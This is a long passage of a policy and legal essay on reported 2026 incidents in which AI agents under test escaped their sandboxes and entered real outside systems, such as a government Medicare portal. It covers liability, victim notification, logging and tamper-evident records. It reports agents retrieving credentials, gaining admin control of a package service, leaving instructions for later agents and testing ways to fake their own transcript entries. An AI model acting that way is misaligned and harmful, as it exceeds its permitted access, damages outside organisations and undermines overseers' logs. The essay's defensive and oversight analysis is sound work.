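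A developer whose agent has left stolen passwords on a public site, or a program running on someone's server, seems to be in the same position as the driver. Because of the words "should realize", this duty could begin while the evidence is still in a transcript that nobody has opened, whereas the deadlines in breach laws mostly start only once somebody knows about the breach.

The Restatement's duty is limited to physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to tangible property. It would cover an agent that interfered with the controls of a water plant. But most of the losses in 2026 were copied data, replaced credentials and staff time, and courts often refuse to compensate purely economic loss caused by carelessness. Whether deleted records count as damaged property is disputed.

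The 1972 English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* shows how courts limit liability for lost profits. Contractors cut the power cable to a steelworks. The owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit on that batch, but not the profit on four more batches that it couldn't melt while the power was off. One reason is that a single power cut can hurt thousands of businesses, so liability for all their lost profits would have no sensible limit.

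That reason is weak once a developer has found an intrusion in its transcripts, because it then knows who the victim is. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), Australia's High Court allowed potato growers to recover their losses from a company that had supplied diseased seed potatoes to a neighbouring farm. The growers' crops were healthy, but they had lost their export market. The court ruled for them partly because the company could have known who they were and they had no way to protect themselves. An organisation that has never heard of the intrusion affecting it is at least as unable to protect itself. This is an argument by analogy, and courts in other countries are less willing to allow such claims, so anyone relying on it would need legal advice.

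A claim for failing to warn also covers only the harm that a warning would have prevented. Suppose the agent that stole the small Californian software company's cloud keys posted them publicly in March, the developer found the transcript on 1 June, and a criminal used the keys on 10 June to run up a $30,000 bill. An email to the company on 2 June would have prevented the loss. If the criminal had used the keys on 20 May, the email would have come too late, and the company would have to argue that the developer should have contained the agent or read the transcript earlier. Either way, a court might reject the claim because the loss is purely economic.

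People whose data an agent read may have a better claim than the organisation that held it. Sparke Helmore raises the possibility of suing an AI company in Australia for a serious invasion of privacy, and of using court orders to obtain more information from the company, which could force it to disclose a transcript. The claim doesn't require financial loss, but the invasion must be intentional or reckless. Carelessness with a sandbox isn't enough, though ignoring repeated alerts might be.

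New EU product-liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and the loss of personal files as damage. They are of limited use here because only individuals can claim, the data must not be for professional use, and the product must have been put on the market. An unreleased model therefore falls outside these rules, much as it falls outside the AI Act.

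### Whether computer-crime law reaches the developer

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". The UK's Computer Misuse Act requires that the person knew the access was unauthorised. Both offences depend on what a person intended or knew, and an AI agent isn't a legal person. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as real in its reasoning, but there is no sign that staff read that reasoning at the time, so it is poor evidence of what anyone at Anthropic knew.

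A prosecutor could reply that the developer intended a break-in because it told the agent to hack something. Under the UK act, the intent need not be directed at any particular computer. Hacking evaluations are therefore legally riskier than ordinary research tasks, but a prosecutor would still have difficulty proving knowledge, because Irregular's staff believed that the target existed only in their simulation. In the Medicare case, nobody had even told the agent to attack.

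The position changes when staff learn of the access and let the agent carry on, since continuing is then arguably their choice. Deliberate ignorance can also count as knowledge. The US Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case, that this requires a person to believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who suspected intrusions and told staff not to look might meet that test, but a developer that never thought of searching its transcripts wouldn't.

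The US act also allows victims to sue if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating and restoring systems, which negligence law tends to exclude. But a victim still has to show a violation, which requires intent, and the act bars claims for negligent software design. It therefore gives little help to an organisation whose systems an agent entered without being told to.

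To avoid the problem of intent, the Australian review recommends that officials consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both (Recommendation 8). According to Bot Mutiny, the offence would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". A prosecutor would examine the company's precautions instead of looking for an employee with criminal intent.

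Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. If someone acting for a company bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery. The drafters of an AI offence would have to decide whether the company or the prosecution must prove whether the company's steps were reasonable. Putting the burden on the company would suit these cases better, because the company has the transcripts, alerts and test configuration. It would also give developers a strong reason to keep those records.

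However, the offence could discourage companies from notifying victims. It would punish a company for letting an agent cause harm, so a company that admitted doing so would give prosecutors evidence against it. The drafters could reduce this problem by counting a prompt warning to the victim as one of the reasonable steps, since a warning can prevent much of the later harm.

OpenAI won't face criminal penalties over the Medicare intrusion, and Albanese didn't directly answer when asked whether the intrusion would have broken the proposed laws. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that executives should be criminally liable because AI companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. California's $1 million limit supports his argument, at least on the size of fines.

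### Does liability discourage disclosure?

People who want to protect developers from liability can point to the 2026 cases, in which most victims had noticed nothing and the evidence was in the developers' own files. If every intrusion a developer finds leads to a lawsuit, its lawyers will advise it to search less and write less down. Victims will then get neither compensation nor a chance to change their passwords.

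The opposing argument concerns preventing intrusions. Isolating a test environment, monitoring its traffic and stopping runs after an alert all cost money and slow research down. If strangers pay for the damage instead of the developer, the developer has less reason to spend on prevention. A safe harbour, a rule that shields those who meet its conditions from liability or penalties, could weaken that incentive further by protecting a careless company that did no more than report the harm by email.

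Invented numbers help show what each side is missing. Suppose an intrusion exposes a developer to $1 million in liability, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it if the developer says nothing. The table shows the developer's expected cost as the law adds measures one at a time.

| What the developer does | Liability only | Add a $5 million penalty for concealment | Also halve liability for those who tell | Also apply the penalty to those who never search |
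|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Searches, finds it and stays silent | $100,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Searches, finds it and tells the victim | $1 million | $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Under liability law alone, telling the victim costs the developer ten times as much as staying silent. A penalty for concealment and a discount for disclosure together make disclosing cheaper than concealing, but not looking for harm is still by far the cheapest option. Disclosure becomes the developer's best choice only when the law also penalises a developer that should have looked for harm and didn't.

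More generally, let L be the liability, a the share of it that remains for a developer that tells, q the chance of outside discovery and P the penalty for concealment. Telling is cheaper than knowing silence if:

aL < q(L + P)

Without a discount (a = 1) and with q = 0.1, the penalty has to exceed nine times the liability. A discount that halves the liability (a = 0.5) lowers this threshold to four times the full liability. Raising q to 0.5, for instance through outside reviewers and researchers who search for traces, lowers it to the liability itself, even without a discount. Better outside detection therefore greatly reduces the penalty needed.

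The example leaves out the cost of searching, which makes ignorance even more attractive. It also leaves out the reputational damage of being caught, which makes ignorance less attractive, and the harm that an early warning prevents. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched and published in 2026, although they could have saved money by doing neither, so expected legal costs don't fully explain their decisions.

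### Evidence from data breaches and aviation

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that breach-notification laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by a modest 6.1% on average. The paper compared US states before and after they adopted such laws, using consumer reports from 2002 to 2009. The estimate doesn't show how much of the reduction came from companies taking more care and how much from customers protecting themselves after a notice. Either response would be welcome if developers had to disclose harms caused by AI agents, but identity theft is only one of those harms.

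Companies also appear to hide their worst cyberattacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, studied how the share prices of listed US companies reacted to attacks. Prices fell by about 0.7% when a company disclosed an attack itself, and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered one that it had withheld. Investors may have been punishing the concealment, but the researchers favour the explanation that managers withheld the more severe attacks. If AI developers behave similarly, a voluntary system will mostly collect reports of mild intrusions.

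Aviation provides the best argument for protecting people who report. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn those at other airlines. Likewise, in spring 2026, several developers were running tests with similar faults, and none knew about the others' escapes.

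In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report to the regulator, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the regulator waives the penalty for a pilot who reported within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or a pilot who has broken the rules in the previous five years, and the regulator can still record the violation.

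Legal protection for people who report incidents can greatly increase reporting. After a 2001 Danish law made reports confidential and free of penalties, the country's air traffic controllers filed 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close to one another rose much less, to 40 or 50. Most of the increase came from smaller events that controllers had not bothered, or dared, to report before.

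Aviation is a good model for an agent that got out of its sandbox and did no damage, but a poor one for an intrusion. A near miss in the air leaves no victim who needs to replace passwords, so NASA can safely remove the identifying details from the report. After an intrusion, the affected organisation needs those details most. The aviation waiver also protects individual pilots, whose livelihood depends on their licence, while a developer is a large company that can afford to pay for damage. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, so its closest equivalent for AI wouldn't excuse a developer whose agent had harmed someone.

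### Protecting the report without excusing the carelessness

A law can protect a report without excusing the conduct it describes. In Recommendation 4, the Australian review recommends that the government explore protections for developers and others who disclose AI incidents and near misses, "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". Under those protections, a company can tell Australia's cyber agencies about an attack, and regulators generally can't use that information as the basis for action against the company. Regulators can still investigate using their own powers, and victims can still sue.

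That arrangement addresses much of the concern that lawyers will advise silence, and it does little harm to victims. It would be better if the protection depended on telling the affected organisation within a few days and preserving the transcript and logs. As in aviation, the protection shouldn't cover deliberate or repeated failures, so a company that had ignored three alerts about the same sandbox shouldn't get leniency after the fourth.

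Employees also need protection, since they may find an intrusion that their managers would prefer to keep quiet. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. AGORA's text of the act doesn't list affected organisations among the permitted recipients, so an engineer who emailed a small company that an agent had taken its passwords would have to rely on other laws for protection. Most such intrusions also fall far below the catastrophic threshold. Extending the protection to a plain factual warning to the victim would place almost no burden on a law-abiding developer.

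## Giving notice to the affected organisation and the public

None of the breach laws or AI-safety rules clearly required a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent had entered, so in 2026 each developer decided when to give notice, whom to tell and how much to reveal. Anthropic sent its first notices within days of finding the intrusions. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. That notification is unusually well documented because the responsible minister released almost 100 pages of correspondence in November after a senator asked for it, Information Age reports.

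### What the agent did at Services Australia

The agent had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. It ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI expected the agent to use published statistics. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics body. It then broke into the Medicare portal at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time.

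Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and several news reports give the date as 18 June. Both dates are right, since 4 a.m. on the 19th in Canberra is 11 a.m. on the 18th in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) mixes time zones by counting 84 days from 18 June, a Californian date, to OpenAI's email of 10 September, an Australian one. In Australian dates, OpenAI sent the email after 83 days and the agency read it after 84. OpenAI dates its own discovery of the intrusion to mid-August, but the released documents show that its security team had recorded it by 12 August.

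OpenAI's description of what the agent reached became more serious over time. In the email, the company wrote that the model had read parts of program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, personal information or patient records. Eighteen days later, OpenAI published a statement and apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which Gibson (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. OpenAI now wrote that the model had also run commands, reviewed source code and retrieved credentials, but had still seen no individual patient records. The credentials matter most to the agency because, if it relied on the email, it had no reason to replace them.

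There is some dispute about whether this was a break-in. According to Bot Mutiny, the news site The Record examined archived copies of the portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had allowed guest access, and that the site's own code requested statistics from an address that required no login. The files the agent wrote may have been chart images, which the portal had generated for every chart request since at least 2018. These findings could explain how the agent obtained statistics, but not the commands, the credentials or the source code. OpenAI disclosed those details only after The Record's analysis. The agent's activity logs could settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them by early October.

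### The other Australian sites

OpenAI's statement covered four agencies. The company says that its agents accessed no individual's records at any of them.

| Agency | What the agents reached, according to OpenAI | OpenAI's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Internal files, source code, credentials and aggregate statistics | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Settings and aggregate survey results, using an access key that the agents found exposed | 10 September |
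| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Settings, job records and logs, through a public crime map | 18 September |
| AIHW | Statistics that appear to have been public | 24 September |

AIHW heard last because OpenAI considered the access consistent with public use and therefore below its threshold for disclosure. OpenAI's statement doesn't define that threshold. OpenAI's agents had also tried to get past AIHW's access controls, and OpenAI says these attempts failed. AIHW is better placed to check that because it has the server logs, so a developer should report serious attempts even if it believes they failed.

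ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported another case on 2 October, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) refers to OpenAI's notice of a sixth government site.

### What caused the delay

From the intrusion to the prime minister's announcement took 97 days, which fall into four stages.

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Length |
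|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hasn't discovered the intrusion | 19 June to 12 August | at most 54 days |
| OpenAI investigates | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| The email sits unread | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| The agency and the government respond | 11 to 24 September | 13 days |

Late discovery accounts for more than half of the total. OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The email supports this, because after four weeks of investigation OpenAI still told the agency that it had no evidence of access to credentials, so waiting had not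 made the notice reliable. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the email had sat unread for just as long, the agency would have known on 13 August, 29 days sooner.

Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Albanese criticised both the channel and the delay, and called the manner of notification "unacceptable". OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, which the agency's security staff checked once a day. OpenAI sent the email mid-morning on Wednesday in San Francisco. It arrived at 2.42 on Thursday morning in Canberra, and staff saw it at 2.12 the following afternoon. A phone call at four on Wednesday afternoon, Californian time, would have reached Canberra at nine on Thursday morning.

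The choice of channel directly caused a delay of only a day and a half, but it may also have slowed the response that followed. OpenAI's email was about a "security vulnerability", and it went to an inbox where staff expect reports of possible weaknesses. They therefore set out to check whether the weakness was real, and the agency's head of information security told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". But OpenAI had also written that its model had already been inside the server, which warranted searching the logs and calling the sender the same day.

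Services Australia did not begin validating the reported weakness until Monday 14 September, after a weekend. It confirmed the weakness on Tuesday and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cybersecurity, that day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learned of it nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, 11 days after reading its offer of a briefing and supporting evidence. The agency's delay doesn't excuse OpenAI's, since Kwon accepted that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email.

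OpenAI also missed a chance to raise the matter in person. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and later said that Altman had not mentioned the incident. Altman may not have known about it, but a company that has found its agent inside a government system should tell the executives who are about to meet that government.

Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September, and Kwon apologised again in person at the inquiry. The company also offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from a $1 billion fund.

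*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and send them regular updates. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that Anthropic would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". OpenAI had already begun giving notice faster by then. It told the New South Wales government about the bushfire intrusion within days of finding it, although it was under intense public pressure at the time.

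### A procedure for the developer

The Services Australia case suggests five steps.

1. **Send a short first notice within one working day of confirming that an agent entered a real outside system.** The developer needs to know that the target was real and roughly when the access happened. It doesn't need to know why the agent did it or how the sandbox failed.
2. **Reach a named person and get a reply.** Many websites publish a security contact in a file called security.txt. If there is none, the developer can ring the organisation's main number and ask for the head of IT or security. It should send the notice by email and also phone, and an automatic reply doesn't count as confirmation.
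3. **Involve the national cyber agency.** The developer should copy it into the first notice if the affected organisation is a public body or runs an essential service. For a private company, it can usually wait a day for a reply before asking the agency to help make contact.
4. **Send the evidence the recipient needs to search its logs.** Times, addresses and file names belong in the first notice. Relevant parts of the transcript should follow as soon as the two sides have a secure way to exchange them, without the recipient having to request them.
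5. **Follow up on a fixed date, even with nothing new to report.** If an earlier statement turns out to be wrong, the developer should phone with the correction at once and not leave it for a public statement.

OpenAI notified Services Australia and the Victorian health department on the same day. If it sent notices in batches, one agency may have waited while the company investigated the other's case. A developer with dozens of cases should send each notice as soon as it is ready, and should first prepare those that involve stolen credentials or a program left running.

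Some recipients have no security team. The retired owner of a hobby site, for example, may think a message about an AI break-in is a scam, and may not know how to save a log. The developer should write to such a person in plain language, ask the hosting company to preserve its records, and offer to pay for the clean-up.

An organisation that receives reports need only check for ordinary tip-offs once a day, but it can set up an automatic reply with a phone number for reporting an actual break-in. Whoever reads a message should first ask whether someone has already got in. If so, the organisation should start an investigation that day.

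### What a notice should contain

A first notice can fit on one page. It should tell the recipient:

- who is writing, and how to check that the message is genuine
- which system the agent entered, and when, in UTC
- which addresses and accounts it used
- what it read, copied, changed or left behind, and what the developer doesn't yet know
- whether the agent has stopped
- which credentials to replace and which logs to keep
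- where any copied data is now, and who can open it
- whom else the developer has told, and whether it plans to publish
- who will answer questions, and when the next update will come.

The developer should leave passwords, personal data and a working description of the attack out of the notice, because it may go to a shared inbox that several people read. The developer shouldn't write that it found "no evidence" of something unless it explains where it looked.

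Here is a first notice for an invented case in which an agent run by a company, Larkfield AI, entered a county library's server.

> **Subject: Our AI agent entered your reports server on 2 March. Please keep your logs.**
>
> Dear Ms Okafor,
>
> An AI agent that we were testing entered reports.harbourlibrary.example without your permission on 2 March 2027, between 14:05 and 14:31 UTC. We found this today, 3 March, and have stopped the test. We are still investigating, so some of what follows may change.
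>
> The agent connected from 203.0.113.24. It read two settings files, copied a table of monthly visitor totals and created a file called check.txt. One of the settings files contains a database password. We don't yet know whether the agent used that password or opened any member records.
>
> Please replace the password today and keep all logs from 1 March onwards. The agent got in through the page's export function, so please switch that off if you can. We will explain the weakness by phone.
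>
> We hold a copy of what the agent took. Three members of our investigation team can open it, and we will not use it for training. We have also informed the national cyber agency. We will not publish anything that identifies you before we have spoken to you.
>
> To check that this message is genuine, call the number on our website's security page and quote case 1184. Please confirm that you have received it. If we have not heard from you by noon tomorrow, we will phone the library. We will write again on 5 March, whether or not we have learned more.
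>
> Daniel Reyes, head of incident response, Larkfield AI

Larkfield reports an intrusion in the subject line, so nobody should mistake the message for a tip about a possible weakness. The library's staff can check the times and the address against their own logs, so they can act on the message without accepting Larkfield's account. The sentence about member records is uncomfortable for Larkfield to write, but it may lead the library to start assessing its legal duties that day.

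### What carries over from vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers have an established process for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder privately tells the software's maker, the maker fixes the flaw, and the two publish the details on an agreed date. If the maker does nothing, the finder usually publishes after a deadline. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally allows 90 days.

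In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox through a flaw in Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. OpenAI reported the flaw privately to JFrog, which has since fixed it, according to Fortune (2026). Private disclosure suits a flaw like this because publishing it early could have shown attackers how to break into other companies that use Artifactory.

After an intrusion, the developer should contact the affected organisation privately through its security contact, keep the technique secret until there is a fix, and agree on a publication date.

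The timing used for disclosing software flaws doesn't suit intrusions. A researcher who has only found a flaw can wait while the maker fixes it, since there may be no victim yet. After an intrusion, stolen passwords can already be used and evidence is expiring. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days would lose its records of the intrusion in the 90 days Project Zero allows for a fix.

A researcher who reports a flaw is offering help and can reasonably hope for thanks or a reward, but a developer whose agent exploited the flaw is reporting harm that it caused and may have to pay for. The developer therefore shouldn't ask for confidentiality or a promise not to sue in return for evidence.

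The developer also cannot rely on the legal protection that security researchers often get. Many organisations promise not to take legal action against people who test their systems within published limits. Those limits usually forbid copying more data than is needed to prove a flaw exists. An agent that retrieves credentials and source code has gone well beyond those limits, and its developer never set out to test the organisation's security.

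Threatening to publish can push a slow software maker to fix a flaw, but it is a poor way to treat an organisation that an AI agent has harmed. If the organisation ignores repeated notices and its customers are at risk, the agent's developer should notify the national cyber agency or the privacy regulator.

When the flaw is in software that other organisations also use, the developer has to tell the software maker how the flaw works and separately tell the affected organisation what the agent did. The affected organisation shouldn't have to wait until the maker has a fix.

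### OpenAI's disclosure framework

In September, OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki episode and promised a framework for public reports. It argued that neither it nor the AI field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that OpenAI had already signed such a standard, the EU's Code of Practice, whose deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident.

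OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with reports on six cases. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case for review by safety and alignment staff, who put it on one of three tracks. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI aims to publish a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, and the article gives no target for them. An employee who thinks a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if the reviewers disagree.

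Fried and Sabin don't say when the six or 12 days start. Each target belongs to a track, so the count most likely starts on the day reviewers assign the case to that track. The time before then, including any months when nobody had noticed the intrusion, wouldn't count.

Whether OpenAI meets its own target can depend on when the count starts. If the 12-day target had applied to the Medicare case and the count had started on 12 August, when OpenAI had a record of the intrusion, the deadline would have been 28 August. If the count had started when reviewers assigned the case to a track, and they had done so on 10 September, the day of the email, the deadline would have been 28 September. OpenAI published its statement on 28 September, which would have been a month late under the first count and on time under the second.

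Probably neither target would have applied, because OpenAI says the slower track will generally cover complex cases involving third parties. The fixed deadlines therefore mostly cover simple cases and cases with no outside victim. They are also deadlines for reporting to the public, and an affected organisation shouldn't have to wait for a public report.

It would be better to start the notice period when a staff member confirms from the transcript that an agent entered an outside system. The developer can record that date, and an auditor can check it. Flagged transcripts should also have to be read within a set time, because otherwise the developer could postpone the deadline by delaying the reading.

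### When to publish

A developer should normally tell the affected organisation before it tells the public. OpenAI left the Medicare intrusion out of the six cases it published on 16 September, which was reasonable at that point because Services Australia had confirmed the weakness only the day before. The released messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A developer can avoid this by giving the organisation a proposed date and a draft announcement in its first few messages.

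But the organisation shouldn't be able to delay publication indefinitely. Public disclosure can prompt other developers to search their own transcripts, as it did at Anthropic. One compromise is for the developer to publish only the basic facts, such as that an agent under test entered a public body's server and took credentials, within 12 business days of first notifying the organisation. The developer can add the organisation's name and the technical details once the organisation has fixed the weakness and had a chance to tell the people affected.

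OpenAI's framework allows the company to issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating. But the company can also delay details for security or legal reasons, or because of responsible-disclosure obligations. A developer that delays details should give the reason and a date for reconsidering the delay, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it protects a victim or the company.

Sometimes the developer has to tell the public sooner. An announcement may be the only way to reach people the developer can't identify, such as the ChatGPT users whose images OpenAI's agents posted, or strangers who may still be downloading malicious software that an agent published.

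### False alarms and flaws that nobody has fixed

The main argument against early notice is that some notices will be wrong. A small organisation may take its website offline and pay a consultant over an attack that reached only a simulation. Repeated false alarms would also make recipients more likely to ignore later notices.

A simple comparison shows how sure a developer needs to be. Let p be the probability that the intrusion is real, C the cost of a false alarm to the recipient, and H the harm it avoids by hearing now and not at the end of the investigation. Writing now is better on average if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

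p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a false alarm costs the recipient $2,000 in staff time, while an early warning of a real intrusion saves it $20,000. The developer should then write as soon as p exceeds about 9%. In the earlier example of a transcript search, 1.9% of flags were correct after the automatic filter, so it would be too early to write. After the full reading, 65% were correct, so writing would be worthwhile even before a person had investigated, although it makes sense to spend a few minutes checking that the target is real.

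If an early warning would save only $500, as might be the case when an agent seems to have read only public statistics, the threshold rises to 80%. The developer can then reasonably finish its investigation first, which makes OpenAI's later notice to AIHW easier to defend than its delay at Services Australia. The figures are invented, but whatever the values, the more an organisation could lose while it waits, the less certain the developer needs to be.

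The risk of exposing a flaw before anyone has fixed it is a weak reason to delay a private notice, because the organisation can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. OpenAI knew for at least 29 days how its model had got into a government health portal, and during that time anyone else who found the same way in could have used it. A private notice could still reach the wrong person, but the developer can reduce that risk by explaining the technique only by phone or in an encrypted message.

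The objection is much stronger against publication. Even a statement that omits the technique can help an attacker if it names the site. The Record's reporters used archived copies of the Medicare portal's pages to work out how it handled guests, and an attacker could have done the same. By the time Albanese named the portal, Services Australia had been working on its defences for ten days.

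## What to log and how long to keep it

A developer can send a useful first notice within a day only if it already has records of which systems its agent accessed and what the agent took from them. An investigator starts with five questions, and each needs its own records.

| Question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|
| Which agent was it? | The model's name and exact version, its instructions, and the software that gave it its tools |
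| Whose run was it? | A unique run number, the team or contractor that started it, its purpose, and its start and end times |
| Which outside system did it reach? | The destination's name, address and port, the outgoing address the destination saw, and the list of permitted targets on that day |
| What did it do there? | Every tool call and its result in full, with synchronised times, and the credentials it used |
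| What did it take or leave behind? | The name, size and hash of every file moved in either direction, and any accounts it created or programs it left running |

The developer should record the model version at every step, because one intrusion can involve several models. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian, attributes one attack to "a combination of OpenAI models". The developer also has to record which run was using which port on each outgoing public address, and when, because thousands of runs may share one address. Otherwise an affected organisation can supply the right address and time, and the developer still can't tell whose run it was.

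Runs that look unrelated can use the same accounts. In the test at AISI, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A developer with a list of the accounts each agent created can search every other run for those accounts.

The list of permitted targets should contain exact addresses, since a fictional company's name may match a real one. Irregular now recommends rechecking names before every run, because people keep registering new domains. The developer also needs to keep old versions of the list so it can check later whether a connection was allowed when it was made. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and the list could be part of that documentation.

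A developer can keep these records only for runs it knows about. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, it stops the models. Such a system also gives investigators one place to look up a run number.

### Keeping the egress log out of the agent's reach

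An agent may be able to edit any log stored in its own sandbox, and a log on a neighbouring machine can be just as easy to edit. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of the package service between their sandboxes and the internet, so they could probably have altered any log stored on that service.

A safer place to log is a separate gateway at the edge of the network, where the agent has no account. The gateway sends each entry to storage where entries can be added but not changed or deleted until the retention period ends. The staff who run the tests shouldn't be able to delete entries either, since they may want to hide something.

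The gateway has to cover every machine in the test network. According to ComplexDiscovery, the agents that attacked Hugging Face moved from the package service to another machine that had internet access. A log of the sandboxes' connections would have shown only normal traffic to the package service. The package service must also record which run made each request, because the gateway can record only the service's address.

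A list of the sites an agent contacted can be misleading on its own. The agents at Hugging Face ran their attack through ordinary public web services, so such a list might have looked harmless. Also logging the amount of data sent and received gives investigators more evidence.

### How chained hashes reveal tampering

In a chained log, the software computes each entry's hash, or fingerprint, from the entry and the hash before it:

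hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone alters entry 400 of 1,000, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Deleting or inserting an entry breaks the chain in the same way.

An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes and produce a consistent false version. To prevent this, the developer sends the latest hash every few minutes to an outside party, such as an auditor or the contractor, who learns nothing about the log's contents from the hash. The intruder can then rewrite only the entries added since the last hash was sent.

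The chain protects an entry only after the software writes it. Some of OpenAI's agents had tested a way to fake entries in their own transcripts, and a chain would have preserved those fakes. A separate gateway log helps because an agent would have to fake matching entries in both records.

### From an alert to the library's log

The invented notice from Larkfield AI to a county library shows how these records fit together. Larkfield's gateway raised an alert at 14:05 UTC on 2 March 2027, when an agent connected to an address outside its permitted list. The gateway reported such connections but didn't block them, and nobody read the alert until the next morning. One of the records behind it looked like this:

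| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run and step | 58213, step 412 |
| Model | Research model, version 9 |
| Started by | Evaluation team, for a research task on library use |
| Time | 2 March 2027, 14:12:07 UTC |
| Outgoing address and port | 203.0.113.24, port 51844 |
| Destination | reports.harbourlibrary.example, port 443 |
| On the permitted list | No |
| Tool call | Download visitors-monthly.csv |
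| Credential used | None |
| Data received | 22,760 bytes |
| Hash of the saved file | Begins 7c1e90 |
| Hash of the previous record | Begins b42f07 |

The run number and tool call come from the transcript, while the addresses and the amount of data come from the gateway. Larkfield's software joins the two using the time and port. The library then searches its own web server log for the address and finds this line:

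```
203.0.113.24 [02/Mar/2027:09:12:09 -0500] "GET /export/visitors-monthly.csv" 200 18211
```

The library's clock is set five hours behind UTC, so the request arrived at 14:12:09 UTC, two seconds after the time in Larkfield's record. If the other matching requests show the same gap, the clocks probably differ by two seconds. The code 200 means the download succeeded. The library counted 18,211 bytes and Larkfield 22,760 because the gateway also counts encryption and other overhead.

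Finally, the library computes the hash of its own file. If the whole hash matches, beginning with 7c1e90, Larkfield has an exact copy. If not, the file may have changed since March, and the library can try a backup. Any request from that address that appears only in the library's log needs an explanation, since it could come from another run or from a gap in Larkfield's records.

### Logs that nobody reads

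Larkfield had all the evidence on the afternoon of 2 March but did nothing with it until the next day. Real developers have left such evidence unused for months. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

A small sample will usually miss a rare intrusion. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review contained one. If the company had checked a random 5% of those runs, it would have had about a 74% chance (0.95^6) of missing all six. Anthropic hasn't published the percentage it actually checked.

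Sometimes a suitable check exists but runs only on other systems. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails on its released products would have identified the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. A developer should therefore record which checks ran on each log, when they ran, and who read the results. An auditor can then tell a run that staff found clean from one that nobody examined.

People can also dismiss a correct alert. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags on flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use too long. The flags concerned faulty tasks, not intrusions, but people can make the same mistake with any type of alert that is usually wrong. Requiring a written reason for each dismissal makes these mistakes easier to find later.

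### Alert rules for the 2026 cases

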